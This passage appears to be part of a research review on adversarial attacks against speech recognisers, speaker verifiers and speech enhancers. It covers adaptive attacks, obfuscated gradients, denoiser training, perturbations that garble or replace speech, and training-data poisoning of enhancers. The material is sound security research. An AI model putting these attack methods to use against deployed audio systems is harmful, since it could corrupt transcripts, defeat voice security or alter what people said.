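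Perturbations computed without the denoiser are a poor test of it. For example, an attacker could add a mixture of two non-overlapping patterns of equal energy to a recording. One unit of pattern A moves the victim's score by 4, and one unit of pattern B moves it by 3. With an $L_2$ limit of 1, the best mixture is 0.8 units of A and 0.6 units of B, which moves the score by 5. If a denoiser removes A but doubles B, that mixture moves the score by only $2 \times 3 \times 0.6 = 3.6$, so the denoiser seems to help. But a perturbation made entirely of B now moves the score by 6, which is more than the attacker could achieve without the denoiser.

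Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found this effect with handwritten digits. They trained a small network to turn adversarial images back into the originals, and a classifier's error on those images fell from nearly 100% to 2.3%. But when they attacked the two networks as one, the average distortion needed to fool the combination was 0.049, compared with 0.084 for the classifier alone, so the denoiser made the system easier to attack.

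A second denoiser, trained only on Gaussian noise, did nearly as well against the old attacks, with an error of 5.0%, but had the same weakness. It worked against the old attacks while noise-trained denoisers failed on speech, perhaps because digits on a plain background are much simpler than speech.

A denoiser can have blind spots even when its training takes account of the classifier's task. Gu and Rigazio suspected that theirs had them because its training did not, but this can't be the whole explanation. Liao and colleagues used the classifier's outputs to train an image denoiser in 2017, yet with that denoiser in place, Athalye and Carlini used unmodified PGD to reduce the classifier's accuracy to 0% and to make it output any class they chose. Liao's team had trained the denoiser on attacks computed without it, so it had never learned to resist attacks that targeted it.

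Athalye and Carlini argue that security against attackers who are unaware of a defence isn't useful, because any serious attacker would consider that one might be in place. Their argument is convincing for a speech recogniser or a speaker verifier, where the defence is fixed before the attack arrives. It is less convincing for voice protection, because someone who has published a perturbed recording can't recompute the perturbation after a voice cloner picks a denoiser.

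### Obfuscated gradients

An adaptive attack can also fail against a weak defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say a defence has obfuscated gradients when it deprives the attacker of a useful gradient although harmful perturbations still exist. Rounding, randomness, or a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes can cause this. Of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and better attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

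According to Athalye and colleagues, a defence probably has obfuscated gradients if one-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones, if black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, if random search finds perturbations that gradient-based attacks miss, or if an attack with no limit on perturbation size sometimes fails. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cautions that a defence can pass all these checks and still have obfuscated gradients.

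Nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests by 2020, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still weakened or broke all thirteen that they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They recommend attacking the full defence, including any preprocessing, averaging gradients over its randomness at every step, and using a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. Defenders who train on attacks should use strong ones. One image defence trained on attacks that ignored its randomness kept 32% accuracy, whereas ordinary adversarial training of the same architecture kept over 40%.

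One of the thirteen defences was for speech recognition. It transcribes the beginning of a recording separately and flags the recording as adversarial if the result doesn't match the beginning of the full transcript. Its developers had tried an adaptive attack that sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation, which is one of the warning signs. When Tramèr and colleagues optimised the perturbation for both transcripts together, they always succeeded. The median perturbation limit needed rose only from 41 to 46 on a 16-bit scale, or from about 0.00125 to 0.0014 on a scale from -1 to 1.

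### A vocoder defence

An experiment on speaker identification in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of gradient matters. It left out non-adaptive attacks because testing with them makes defences look more effective than they are. The task was to pick the speaker of each of 1,283 recordings from a list of 40 people.

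One of their defences was a vocoder, a network that generates a waveform from a mel-spectrogram. It discards the incoming waveform and synthesises the speech again from its spectrogram. Another was a variational autoencoder, which compresses a spectrogram and reconstructs it. They had trained the autoencoder as a denoiser, to recover clean speech from speech with natural noise and echo.

They attacked both networks in two ways. An attacker without the defence's weights approximates the gradients with BPDA, while one who has the weights can compute them exactly. The table gives identification accuracy in per cent. The iterative attack is PGD under an $L_\infty$ limit.

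| Defence | Gradients through the defence | Clean | Iterative, limit 0.001 | Iterative, limit 0.01 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Autoencoder | Approximate | 90.8 | 71.4 | 34.2 | 71.1 |
| Autoencoder | Exact | 91.6 | 22.3 | 4.1 | 52.5 |
| Vocoder | Approximate | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| Vocoder | Exact | 97.0 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 37.5 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.2 | Exact | 97.0 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 95.3 |
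| Gaussian noise, then vocoder | Exact | 95.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 92.8 |

At a limit of 0.01, the vocoder's accuracy was 99.5% with approximate gradients and 0.8% with exact ones. The approximation was probably so poor because the vocoder generates a new phase for the speech. Its output may sound like the input but differ from it sample by sample, so a gradient computed for the output gives little information about which way to move each input sample.

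With approximate gradients, a one-step attack at the very loud limit of 0.2 cut the vocoder's accuracy to 77.2%, but the iterative attack left it at 92.3%. This was already a warning sign, because iterative attacks are usually stronger. The 99.5% therefore depends largely on keeping the vocoder's weights secret. Since the researchers used a public implementation, an attacker could train a similar vocoder and use its gradients, which might work far better than BPDA.

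Joshi and colleagues recommend adding Gaussian noise before the vocoder. This did not consistently improve on the vocoder alone when attacks used approximate gradients, but it helped a great deal when they used exact gradients. Against exact-gradient attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.01, however, noise without the vocoder did even better. The noise-only figures come from a recogniser whose last two layers had been trained to handle Gaussian noise. They may also be too high, because the study does not mention averaging gradients over different noise draws. The adaptive tests of noise-based purifiers in the previous section had the same problem.

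The combination was much less successful in speaker verification. An iterative attack at a limit of 0.001 raised the EER from 2.20% to 50%, and the vocoder made no difference. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before the vocoder lowered the EER to 27.89%, but raised it on clean speech to 21.29%, which would make the verifier useless.

### Training the denoiser against attacks on itself

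In their 2022 study of a speech recogniser, Joshi and colleagues tried to build a denoiser that survives exact gradients. The victim was a Conformer, a network that combines convolution with attention, trained on the full 960 hours of LibriSpeech. They compared three ways to train a Conv-TasNet denoiser:

1. **Stored attacks.** They ran PGD in advance, with 10 to 200 steps and a range of size limits, and trained the denoiser to recover the clean originals. The only loss was the multi-resolution STFT loss.
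2. **Joint fine-tuning.** Starting from the stored-attack denoiser, they computed fresh seven-step PGD attacks through the denoiser and recogniser during training, then updated both networks to reduce the recogniser's error.
3. **Frozen recogniser.** They computed fresh attacks in the same way but updated only the denoiser.

With $\phi$ for the denoiser's weights, $\theta$ for the recogniser's weights, $y$ for the correct transcript and $J$ for the recogniser's training loss, joint fine-tuning solves

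$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J\big(f_\theta(D_\phi(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation for the current pair of networks, which seven steps of PGD approximate because it can't be computed exactly. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the damage, and new perturbations are then computed against the adjusted networks for the next batch. In the frozen-recogniser scheme, $\theta$ stays fixed and the minimum is over $\phi$ alone. The training limits $\epsilon$ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02.

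The tests used 100 utterances and targeted attacks with exact gradients. Every defended system also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to its input. The table gives WERs in per cent at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01. Every column except the last compares the output with what the person said.

| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 500 steps | PGD, 500 steps, against attacker's phrase |
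|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.53 | 11.56 | 63.63 | 97.81 | 40.71 |
| Noise alone | 4.66 | 13.12 | 65.68 | 101.41 | 16.37 |
| Stored-attack denoiser | 4.95 | 21.65 | 40.61 | 94.05 | 55.40 |
| Adversarially fine-tuned recogniser, no denoiser | 4.73 | 20.48 | 40.42 | 68.84 | 91.07 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 5.22 | 6.00 | 12.19 | 62.36 | 97.94 |
| Frozen recogniser | 5.64 | 9.65 | 10.29 | 25.40 | 100.05 |

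The stored-attack denoiser helped somewhat against seven-step attacks and hardly at all against 500-step attacks. It had learned to predict the likely clean speech from audio with perturbations made for the undefended recogniser. An attack computed through the denoiser produces different perturbations, and the denoiser had learned little about those from the stored examples.

Against the one-step attack, this denoiser was worse than no defence, with a WER of 21.65% compared with 11.56%. The adversarially fine-tuned recogniser had nearly the same problem. This may be because both defences smooth the recogniser's loss, so a gradient measured at the original audio stays accurate over a full-size step. A single step would then do more damage, even though many small steps do less. The study doesn't test this explanation.

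The frozen-recogniser scheme gave by far the best result against 500-step attacks. Its WER of 25.40% still means roughly one error for every four words, so an attacker could make the transcripts unreliable. But the transcripts were not close to the attacker's phrase, with a WER of about 100% against it. All the test attacks aimed for a specific phrase, so an attacker who only wanted to garble the transcript might cause more errors than this.

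On clean speech, the WER rose from 4.53% to 5.64%, and to 5.70% in a second measurement. The random noise makes the results vary slightly between measurements. The stored-attack denoiser, for example, had clean WERs of 4.95% and 4.63%, so small differences between the defences on clean speech mean little.

Added noise can't explain the improvement at this limit, because noise alone didn't help. Its standard deviation was only a tenth of the limit, whereas Joshi and colleagues found in 2021 that speaker identification needed noise about ten times the limit. Noise did help against fainter attacks. At a limit of 0.001, seven-step PGD raised the undefended WER to 25.89%, and noise alone cut this to 10.48%. The stored-attack denoiser lowered it to 5.90%, slightly below the 6.39% of the frozen-recogniser scheme. Training on stored attacks may therefore be enough when perturbations are very small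 and the attack is short.

Protection also ran out at the loud end. At a limit of 0.1, five times the largest used in training, 500 steps raised the frozen-recogniser scheme's WER to 82.84%. The researchers point out that even random noise at this level would seriously damage recognition. Averaged over the two limits, the scheme lowered the WER under 500 steps by 45.08 percentage points, but this combines a decrease of 72 points at 0.01 with one of only 18 at 0.1. Against seven steps, the average decrease over five limits was 22.3 points. (In the abstract, Joshi and colleagues mistakenly call this an increase.)

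### What made the difference

The frozen-recogniser scheme differed from the stored-attack denoiser in two ways. Its loss was the recogniser's error instead of a difference between spectrograms, so the denoiser learned which errors left in the audio cause wrong words. It also computed new attacks against the denoiser during training, so whenever the denoiser fixed one weakness, the next perturbations could target another.

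The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Fine-tuning the denoiser on stored attacks with the recogniser's loss, or on fresh attacks with the STFT loss, could do that. Work on images gives some indirect evidence that a better loss isn't enough. Liao's team used the classifier's outputs in the loss, and their denoiser still failed completely under adaptive attack. Fresh attacks aren't always enough either. Wu and colleagues' Conv-TasNet for spoken digits reached only 41% accuracy after further training on attacks against the whole system.

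Updating only the denoiser, with the recogniser frozen, made the system more robust to long attacks than fine-tuning both networks. When attacks were lengthened from seven steps to 500, the WER rose from 10.29% to 25.40% with the frozen recogniser and from 12.19% to 62.36% with joint fine-tuning. The researchers had frozen the recogniser to preserve its accuracy on clean speech, but clean WER was slightly higher than with joint fine-tuning. Joint fine-tuning may have adapted the system too closely to seven-step attacks, but this is only a guess, since the comparison used one training run of each kind and 100 utterances.

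The same figures show that a short test can be misleading. After seven attack steps, the two schemes look about equally good. Nothing in the 2022 study indicates that the damage to the frozen-recogniser scheme had levelled off by 500 steps. Step count also matters for undefended models. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* reports that the error rates of four speaker verifiers rose rapidly as the number of steps increased from 5 to 200.

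One result suggests that the frozen-recogniser scheme's gradients may be obfuscated. At a limit of 0.1, the one-step attack, FGSM, raised the scheme's WER to 90.05%, while the seven-step attack raised it to only 65.29%. However, FGSM moves every sample by the full limit, so its perturbation may just have been louder. At the more relevant limit of 0.01, damage increased with the number of steps, as it should. The study doesn't mention averaging over the added noise, so a better attack could probably still do somewhat more damage.

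Training a denoiser this way also loses some of the usual advantages of using one. The defender can leave the recogniser unchanged but needs its weights to compute gradients, as well as correct transcripts for the training speech. The loss no longer compares the output with the clean waveform, so it doesn't directly train the denoiser to restore the original sound. The researchers report neither SI-SNR nor results with another recogniser. A denoiser trained this way might therefore work well with one fixed recogniser but be a poor choice for cleaning up audio evidence or protecting several systems at once.

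### Recent tests on Whisper

Recent work on Whisper has used a wider range of attacks, but often without computing them through the defence. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tested eight defences for Whisper-small. Four were forms of adversarial training and four were preprocessing methods, including the diffusion purifier AudioPure. All the perturbations came from the undefended model. The table gives WERs in per cent on LibriSpeech:

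| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training, range of four | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.70–5.86 | 6.17 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 8.13–9.80 | 8.38 |
| MI-FGSM | 77.65 | 16.20–16.98 | 27.33 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.84 | 30.29–39.14 | 42.38 |
| Feature attack | 75.43 | 67.23–71.26 | 70.86 |

Both kinds of defence appear to prevent almost all of the damage from PGD. VMI-FGSM, a variant of MI-FGSM that also uses gradients at points near the current audio, did three to five times as much damage as PGD to the defended systems, though it was only moderately stronger on the undefended model. None of these attacks took the defence into account, so the figures are best read as minimum estimates of the damage that an attacker who knows about the defence could do.

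The feature attack is the researchers' own. A frozen speech network $E$ converts the recording into a sequence of features, the attacker perturbs those, and a frozen vocoder $V$ turns them back into sound:

$$x' = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big), \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|_F}{\|E(x)\|_F} \le 0.1$$

Here $\delta$ perturbs the features, not the waveform, and 50 gradient steps adjust it to make Whisper's correct transcript less likely. The limit also applies to the features, so individual audio samples can change by much more than an $L_\infty$ limit on the waveform would allow. Most of the damage remained after every defence, though resynthesising the speech may have caused part of it, and the attack's size can't be compared directly with PGD's. Still, Joshi and colleagues trained their denoisers only on perturbations added directly to the waveform, so those denoisers could well have the same weakness.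 RoVo's codec-based perturbations, which ordinary enhancers struggled to remove, differ from added noise in a similar way.

Prescott and colleagues computed attacks through the neural codecs they tested with Whisper. They don't present even their strongest attack as the worst case, because they used one fixed schedule for its approximation instead of tuning the schedule to each codec. As a control, they also added random noise with the same $L_\infty$ limit as the attack. At a limit of 0.005, this noise left Whisper's WER at 5.51%, whereas PGD raised it to 76.78%. Running the same control on the frozen-recogniser scheme would help show whether the scheme's high error under loud one-step attacks comes from the attacks' design or just their volume.

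## Attacks on speech enhancement networks themselves

Attackers can also target a speech enhancer itself. Chen and colleagues tested a noise-trained FRCRN, which left perturbations made for a speaker verifier almost untouched. But a faint perturbation computed for an FRCRN can make the network turn clear speech into gibberish, so an enhancer may greatly amplify some perturbations even if it barely changes others.

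FRCRN computes its mask from the input, so a perturbation can change the mask applied to the speech. The output can then change by more than the perturbation's amplitude, which can't happen with a filter whose gains are fixed at 1 or less. Suppose the speech in one frequency bin has an amplitude of 10 and the perturbation has an amplitude of 0.3. If the perturbation makes the mask drop from 1 to 0, the output changes by 10, about 33 times the perturbation's amplitude.

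Dong, Yan and Wang (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Protect Your Privacy on Speech Enhancement System*, attacked a speech enhancer to protect private conversations. They expected the enhancer to cancel perturbations aimed at a speech recogniser, so they tried to make it output silence instead. The recogniser's word error rate on the enhanced speech reached 89.0%.

Amplification was measured by dividing the logarithm of the change in the output by the logarithm of the perturbation's size, and the ratio reached 1.443. At that ratio, a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of 10 changes the output by about 28, and one with a norm of 100 changes it by about 770, so the ratio doesn't mean that the change was 44% larger than the perturbation. The ratio therefore depends on the scale of the audio, which makes it hard to compare between studies.

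### Making speech unintelligible

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked four public enhancers and measured the damage with short-time objective intelligibility (STOI). Taal, Hendriks and colleagues introduced STOI in *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech* (2011). It splits the clean and processed speech into 15 frequency bands and tracks how the loudness of each band rises and falls over segments of 384 milliseconds. The score is the average correlation between the two loudness patterns:

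$$\text{STOI} = \frac{1}{15M}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{corr}\big(x_{j,m},\, \hat{x}_{j,m}\big)$$

Here $x_{j,m}$ is the clean pattern in band $j$ and segment $m$, $\hat{x}_{j,m}$ is the processed pattern after some normalisation, and $M$ is the number of segments. For example, if the clean loudness goes 1, 3, 2, a processed pattern of 2, 6, 4 has a correlation of 1 with it, and a pattern of 3, 1, 2 has a correlation of -1. Higher scores should mean listeners understand more words, but a STOI of 0.8 doesn't mean they understand 80% of them.

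Schwarzer and colleagues used PGD to minimise the STOI of the enhancer's output. They kept the perturbation in each bin at least 12 dB below the level at which a model of hearing predicts that the recording would mask it. The table gives the change in STOI from input to output, averaged over 20 utterances with some echo and background noise at 30 dB:

| Enhancer | Works on | Parameters (millions) | Change without attack | Change under attack |
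|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullSubNet+ | Spectrograms | 8.7 | +0.035 | -0.338 |
| FRCRN | Spectrograms | 10.3 | +0.057 | -1.034 |
| Demucs | Waveforms | 33.5 | +0.031 | -1.082 |
| MP-SENet | Spectrograms | 2.3 | +0.036 | -1.258 |

STOI can't exceed 1, so a fall of more than 1 leaves the output with no positive correlation to the original speech. FullSubNet+ did better, but probably only because its gradients often grew to $10^{30}$ or more, which made the attack numerically unstable. This is a case of obfuscated gradients, and an attack that doesn't need gradients might degrade its output more.

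MP-SENet was the most vulnerable of the four models, although it had removed almost all of AntiFake's protection in one of Kim and colleagues' tests. An enhancer that can remove perturbations aimed at other models is evidently not safe from perturbations aimed at the enhancer itself.

An attack that minimises STOI might produce outputs that score badly but are still understandable, so the researchers also asked 15 audio and multimedia experts to transcribe short clips. The experts understood almost nothing of the attacked output from Demucs, FRCRN and MP-SENet. Their word accuracy was at least 45 percentage points higher on the attacked recordings before enhancement, at 95% confidence, so the enhancers caused the loss of intelligibility.

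In a separate test, the experts picked out the attacked recording 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test had only 12 pairs of clips and the results varied a lot between people and clips, so some listeners may well hear some of the perturbations.

Background noise and echo made little difference to the attacks, although noise would be expected to help by masking the perturbation. The attacks succeeded even without echo and at a signal-to-noise ratio of 70 dB, where the background is effectively silent. Noise mattered more under a stricter limit on how audible the perturbation could be, which weakened the attacks mainly in quiet recordings.

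The researchers also simulated playing the perturbation in a room, so that it picked up the same echo as the speech. The attack still worked against every model except FullSubNet+, but they had to relax the audibility limit by about 6 dB, and slight crackling became audible. With echo recorded in real rooms, STOI fell by more than 0.4 when the background noise was at 30 dB or louder. They didn't test loudspeakers, automatic volume control or call compression, any of which could weaken a perturbation.

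### Other enhancers, other sentences and added noise

The perturbations worked only on the enhancer they were made for. When Schwarzer and colleagues tested each enhancer on perturbations made for the other three, it still raised STOI, a measure of intelligibility, by 0.03 to 0.08, about as much as without an attack. Perturbations made for two versions of Demucs only slightly degraded the output of a third, even when they were allowed to be more audible.

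Schwarzer and colleagues contrast this with a study by Dong and colleagues, which they cite as evidence that audible perturbations can transfer. Dong and colleagues call the transfer weak. The figures in *Adversarial Privacy Protection on Speech Enhancement* (2022), an earlier version of their study, support both descriptions. Perturbations made for the enhancer SEGAN raised the WER after MetricGAN+, another enhancer, by 41.8 percentage points, compared with 58.4 points for perturbations made for MetricGAN+ itself. Perturbations made for MetricGAN+ raised the WER after SEGAN by 19.5 points, compared with 53.2 points for those made for SEGAN. Louder perturbations may transfer better, but the two studies also differed in their enhancers and goals.

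Schwarzer and colleagues next looked for a single perturbation that would work on many sentences. They made this easier by keeping the background noise and echo the same for every sentence, but inaudible perturbations still caused only slight damage. An attacker would therefore usually need to know what someone is about to say, which makes live calls much harder to attack than recordings. The researchers point out that emergency and air-traffic channels use many stock phrases, which an attacker could prepare for.

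They suggest that a defender could combine several enhancers or switch between them at random. This might work, but they didn't test it. An attacker who knew which enhancers were in use could compute one perturbation against all of them. The Demucs experiment doesn't rule this out, because it measured damage only to a version that the perturbation wasn't computed against.

Adding Gaussian noise before enhancement also helped. At 15 dB, the noise disrupted much of the perturbation's effect, but STOI didn't return to normal. At 0 dB, it hid too much of the speech. Noise strong enough to protect the enhancers also made them perform worse on ordinary recordings. The attacks also didn't account for the added noise. In speaker verification, attacks that did account for it overcame much of the protection it gave.

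### Replacing what someone said

Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, set a harder goal, which was to make the enhancer output a different sentence. They trained three enhancers on the same 86 hours of data with the same type of network:

- A direct-mapping enhancer outputs the clean spectrogram itself.
- A masking enhancer outputs a complex mask, as FRCRN does.
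- A diffusion enhancer starts from the noisy spectrogram plus random noise and removes the noise in 25 steps, adding a little fresh noise along the way.

The first two are predictive enhancers, which produce one fixed output for each input. The diffusion enhancer is generative, and its output for the same input varies slightly from run to run.

For each of 100 recordings, the researchers computed a perturbation that would bring the network's output close to clean speech from another person or of another sentence. Five versions of Whisper then transcribed the output. The WERs below measure how much these transcripts differ from the attacker's sentence, so a low WER means the attack succeeded. The SNR compares the original recording with the perturbation.

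| Enhancer | Limits on the perturbation | WER against attacker's sentence (%) | SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mapping | None | 2 | -2.9 |
| Direct mapping | Energy and masking | 20 | 12.9 |
| Masking | Energy and masking | 23 | 12.9 |
| Diffusion | None | 47 | -11.0 |
| Diffusion | Energy and masking | 80 | 7.9 |

When the perturbation was limited, both predictive enhancers output mostly the attacker's words. The perturbation's amplitude was about 23% of the recording's. If the original and the attacker's sentences were equally loud and the enhancer replaced one with the other perfectly, the output would change by up to about six times the size of the perturbation.

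These perturbations were probably audible, however. Makarov and colleagues ran no listening test, but the masking limit let the perturbations exceed the estimated threshold of hearing by up to 20 dB. Without that allowance, the attack on direct mapping failed, with a WER of 137%. It also failed when a tighter limit on the perturbation's energy raised the SNR to 32 dB, about the level of Chen and colleagues' attacks on speaker verifiers. Each attack took only 150 steps, so a longer one might succeed with a quieter perturbation.

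Schwarzer and colleagues also tried to replace sentences, under their much stricter audibility limit. The attack appeared to succeed when measured by STOI, but listeners could make out only a faint, robotic hint of the intended sentence. Destroying speech with an inaudible perturbation seems to be much easier than replacing it.

The two predictive enhancers, one using masking and the other direct mapping, were almost equally easy to attack. A mask can't create sound in an empty bin, but that limit may have given little protection here because noisy recordings have some energy in almost every bin, and this mask could amplify a bin by up to 9 dB.

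### Why the diffusion enhancer resisted

Makarov and colleagues attribute part of the diffusion enhancer's resistance to its random noise. A perturbation that works for one sequence of random draws may fail for the next. When they fixed the noise, the WER for attacks without limits fell from 47% to 27%, so randomness made the attack harder. But 27% is far above the 2% for direct mapping, so something else must have contributed.

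The number of denoising steps mattered at least as much. With the noise still random, the WER was 22% for 15 steps, 47% for 25 and 57% for 35. The extra steps may have made the gradients less useful to the attack. A model trained with a higher maximum noise level was easier to attack (28% WER), and one trained with a lower level was harder to attack (69%). If random noise were the main source of protection, one would expect the opposite.

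A simple calculation suggests that the attack on the diffusion enhancer was weak. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation could subtract the original recording and add the clean target sentence. The enhancer would then receive clean speech and should pass it on nearly unchanged. If the recording and target are equally loud and uncorrelated, this perturbation has twice the energy of the recording, an SNR of -3 dB. The attack on direct mapping found a perturbation about as loud and just as effective. The attack on the diffusion enhancer used one with more than six times as much energy, but nearly half the words were still wrong. This is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

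The attack also doesn't seem to have accounted properly for the random noise. Makarov and colleagues don't describe averaging gradients over several noise draws at each step. Their attack used momentum, but the previous gradient counted only 40% as much as the current one, and the one before that 16%, so this averaged over about two draws.

Tests on images show that a purifier's measured robustness can depend heavily on how it is attacked. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) compares published tests of a diffusion purifier. Its accuracy under attack was 70.64% in the original study, about 47% when other researchers used full gradients and averaged over noise draws, and 16.8% in a test that controlled for the randomness. The original figure was clearly too optimistic, but the last may be too pessimistic for a purifier in use, because a real attacker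 usually can't know the random draws in advance.

Some of diffusion enhancers' resistance to attack may still be real. Yuezhang and Wei found that a diffusion model with its noise fixed reduced the spread among slightly different versions of an image to about a quarter of its original size, instead of amplifying it. If diffusion enhancers do the same with speech, they would be harder to attack even for someone who knew the noise. Makarov and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but could change under a stronger attack.

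### Using an enhancer as a defence

An enhancer that can change speech more freely may remove more of a perturbation, but Makarov and colleagues argue that this flexibility also helps attackers. Traditional Wiener filters, they argue, can hardly change the meaning of a sentence. This is plausible, but they didn't attack a Wiener filter. Flexibility also can't be the only factor, since the diffusion enhancer was the hardest of the three for an attacker to control.

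Flexible enhancers can also invent content when there is no attacker. In *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement*, Shetu, Habets and Brendel (2026) found little invented speech at moderate noise levels. But when the noise was more than about 7 dB louder than the speech, generative enhancers added sounds that were not in the clean original.

Using a public enhancer to protect a recogniser gives attackers a new target, because they can compute gradients through the enhancer even if the recogniser's weights are secret. In Makarov and colleagues' experiment, the attack never used Whisper's gradients, but Whisper still transcribed mostly the attacker's words after predictive enhancement.

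Neither study tests whether an enhancer makes a recogniser safer overall. That would require testing perturbations made for the recogniser with and without the enhancer in front of it, as well as attacks on both together. Both studies used enhancers trained on ordinary noise. A denoiser trained on new attacks generated against it during training, like the one Joshi and colleagues placed before a frozen recogniser, might be much harder to exploit.

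Enhancers trained on public data can also be attacked through that data. *Ouroboros* (Zhou, Huang and Yan, 2026) showed that corrupting part of an enhancer's training data can make it output silence whenever it receives clean speech. The attack worked on both predictive and generative enhancers.

Choosing a diffusion enhancer for its resistance to attacks may also make recognition in ordinary noise worse than it would be with a GAN enhancer. Shetu and colleagues measured Whisper's word error rate on speech slightly quieter than the background noise. It was 39% without enhancement, 32% to 39% after three diffusion-type enhancers, and 26% to 31% after three enhancers trained as GANs, which need only one pass.
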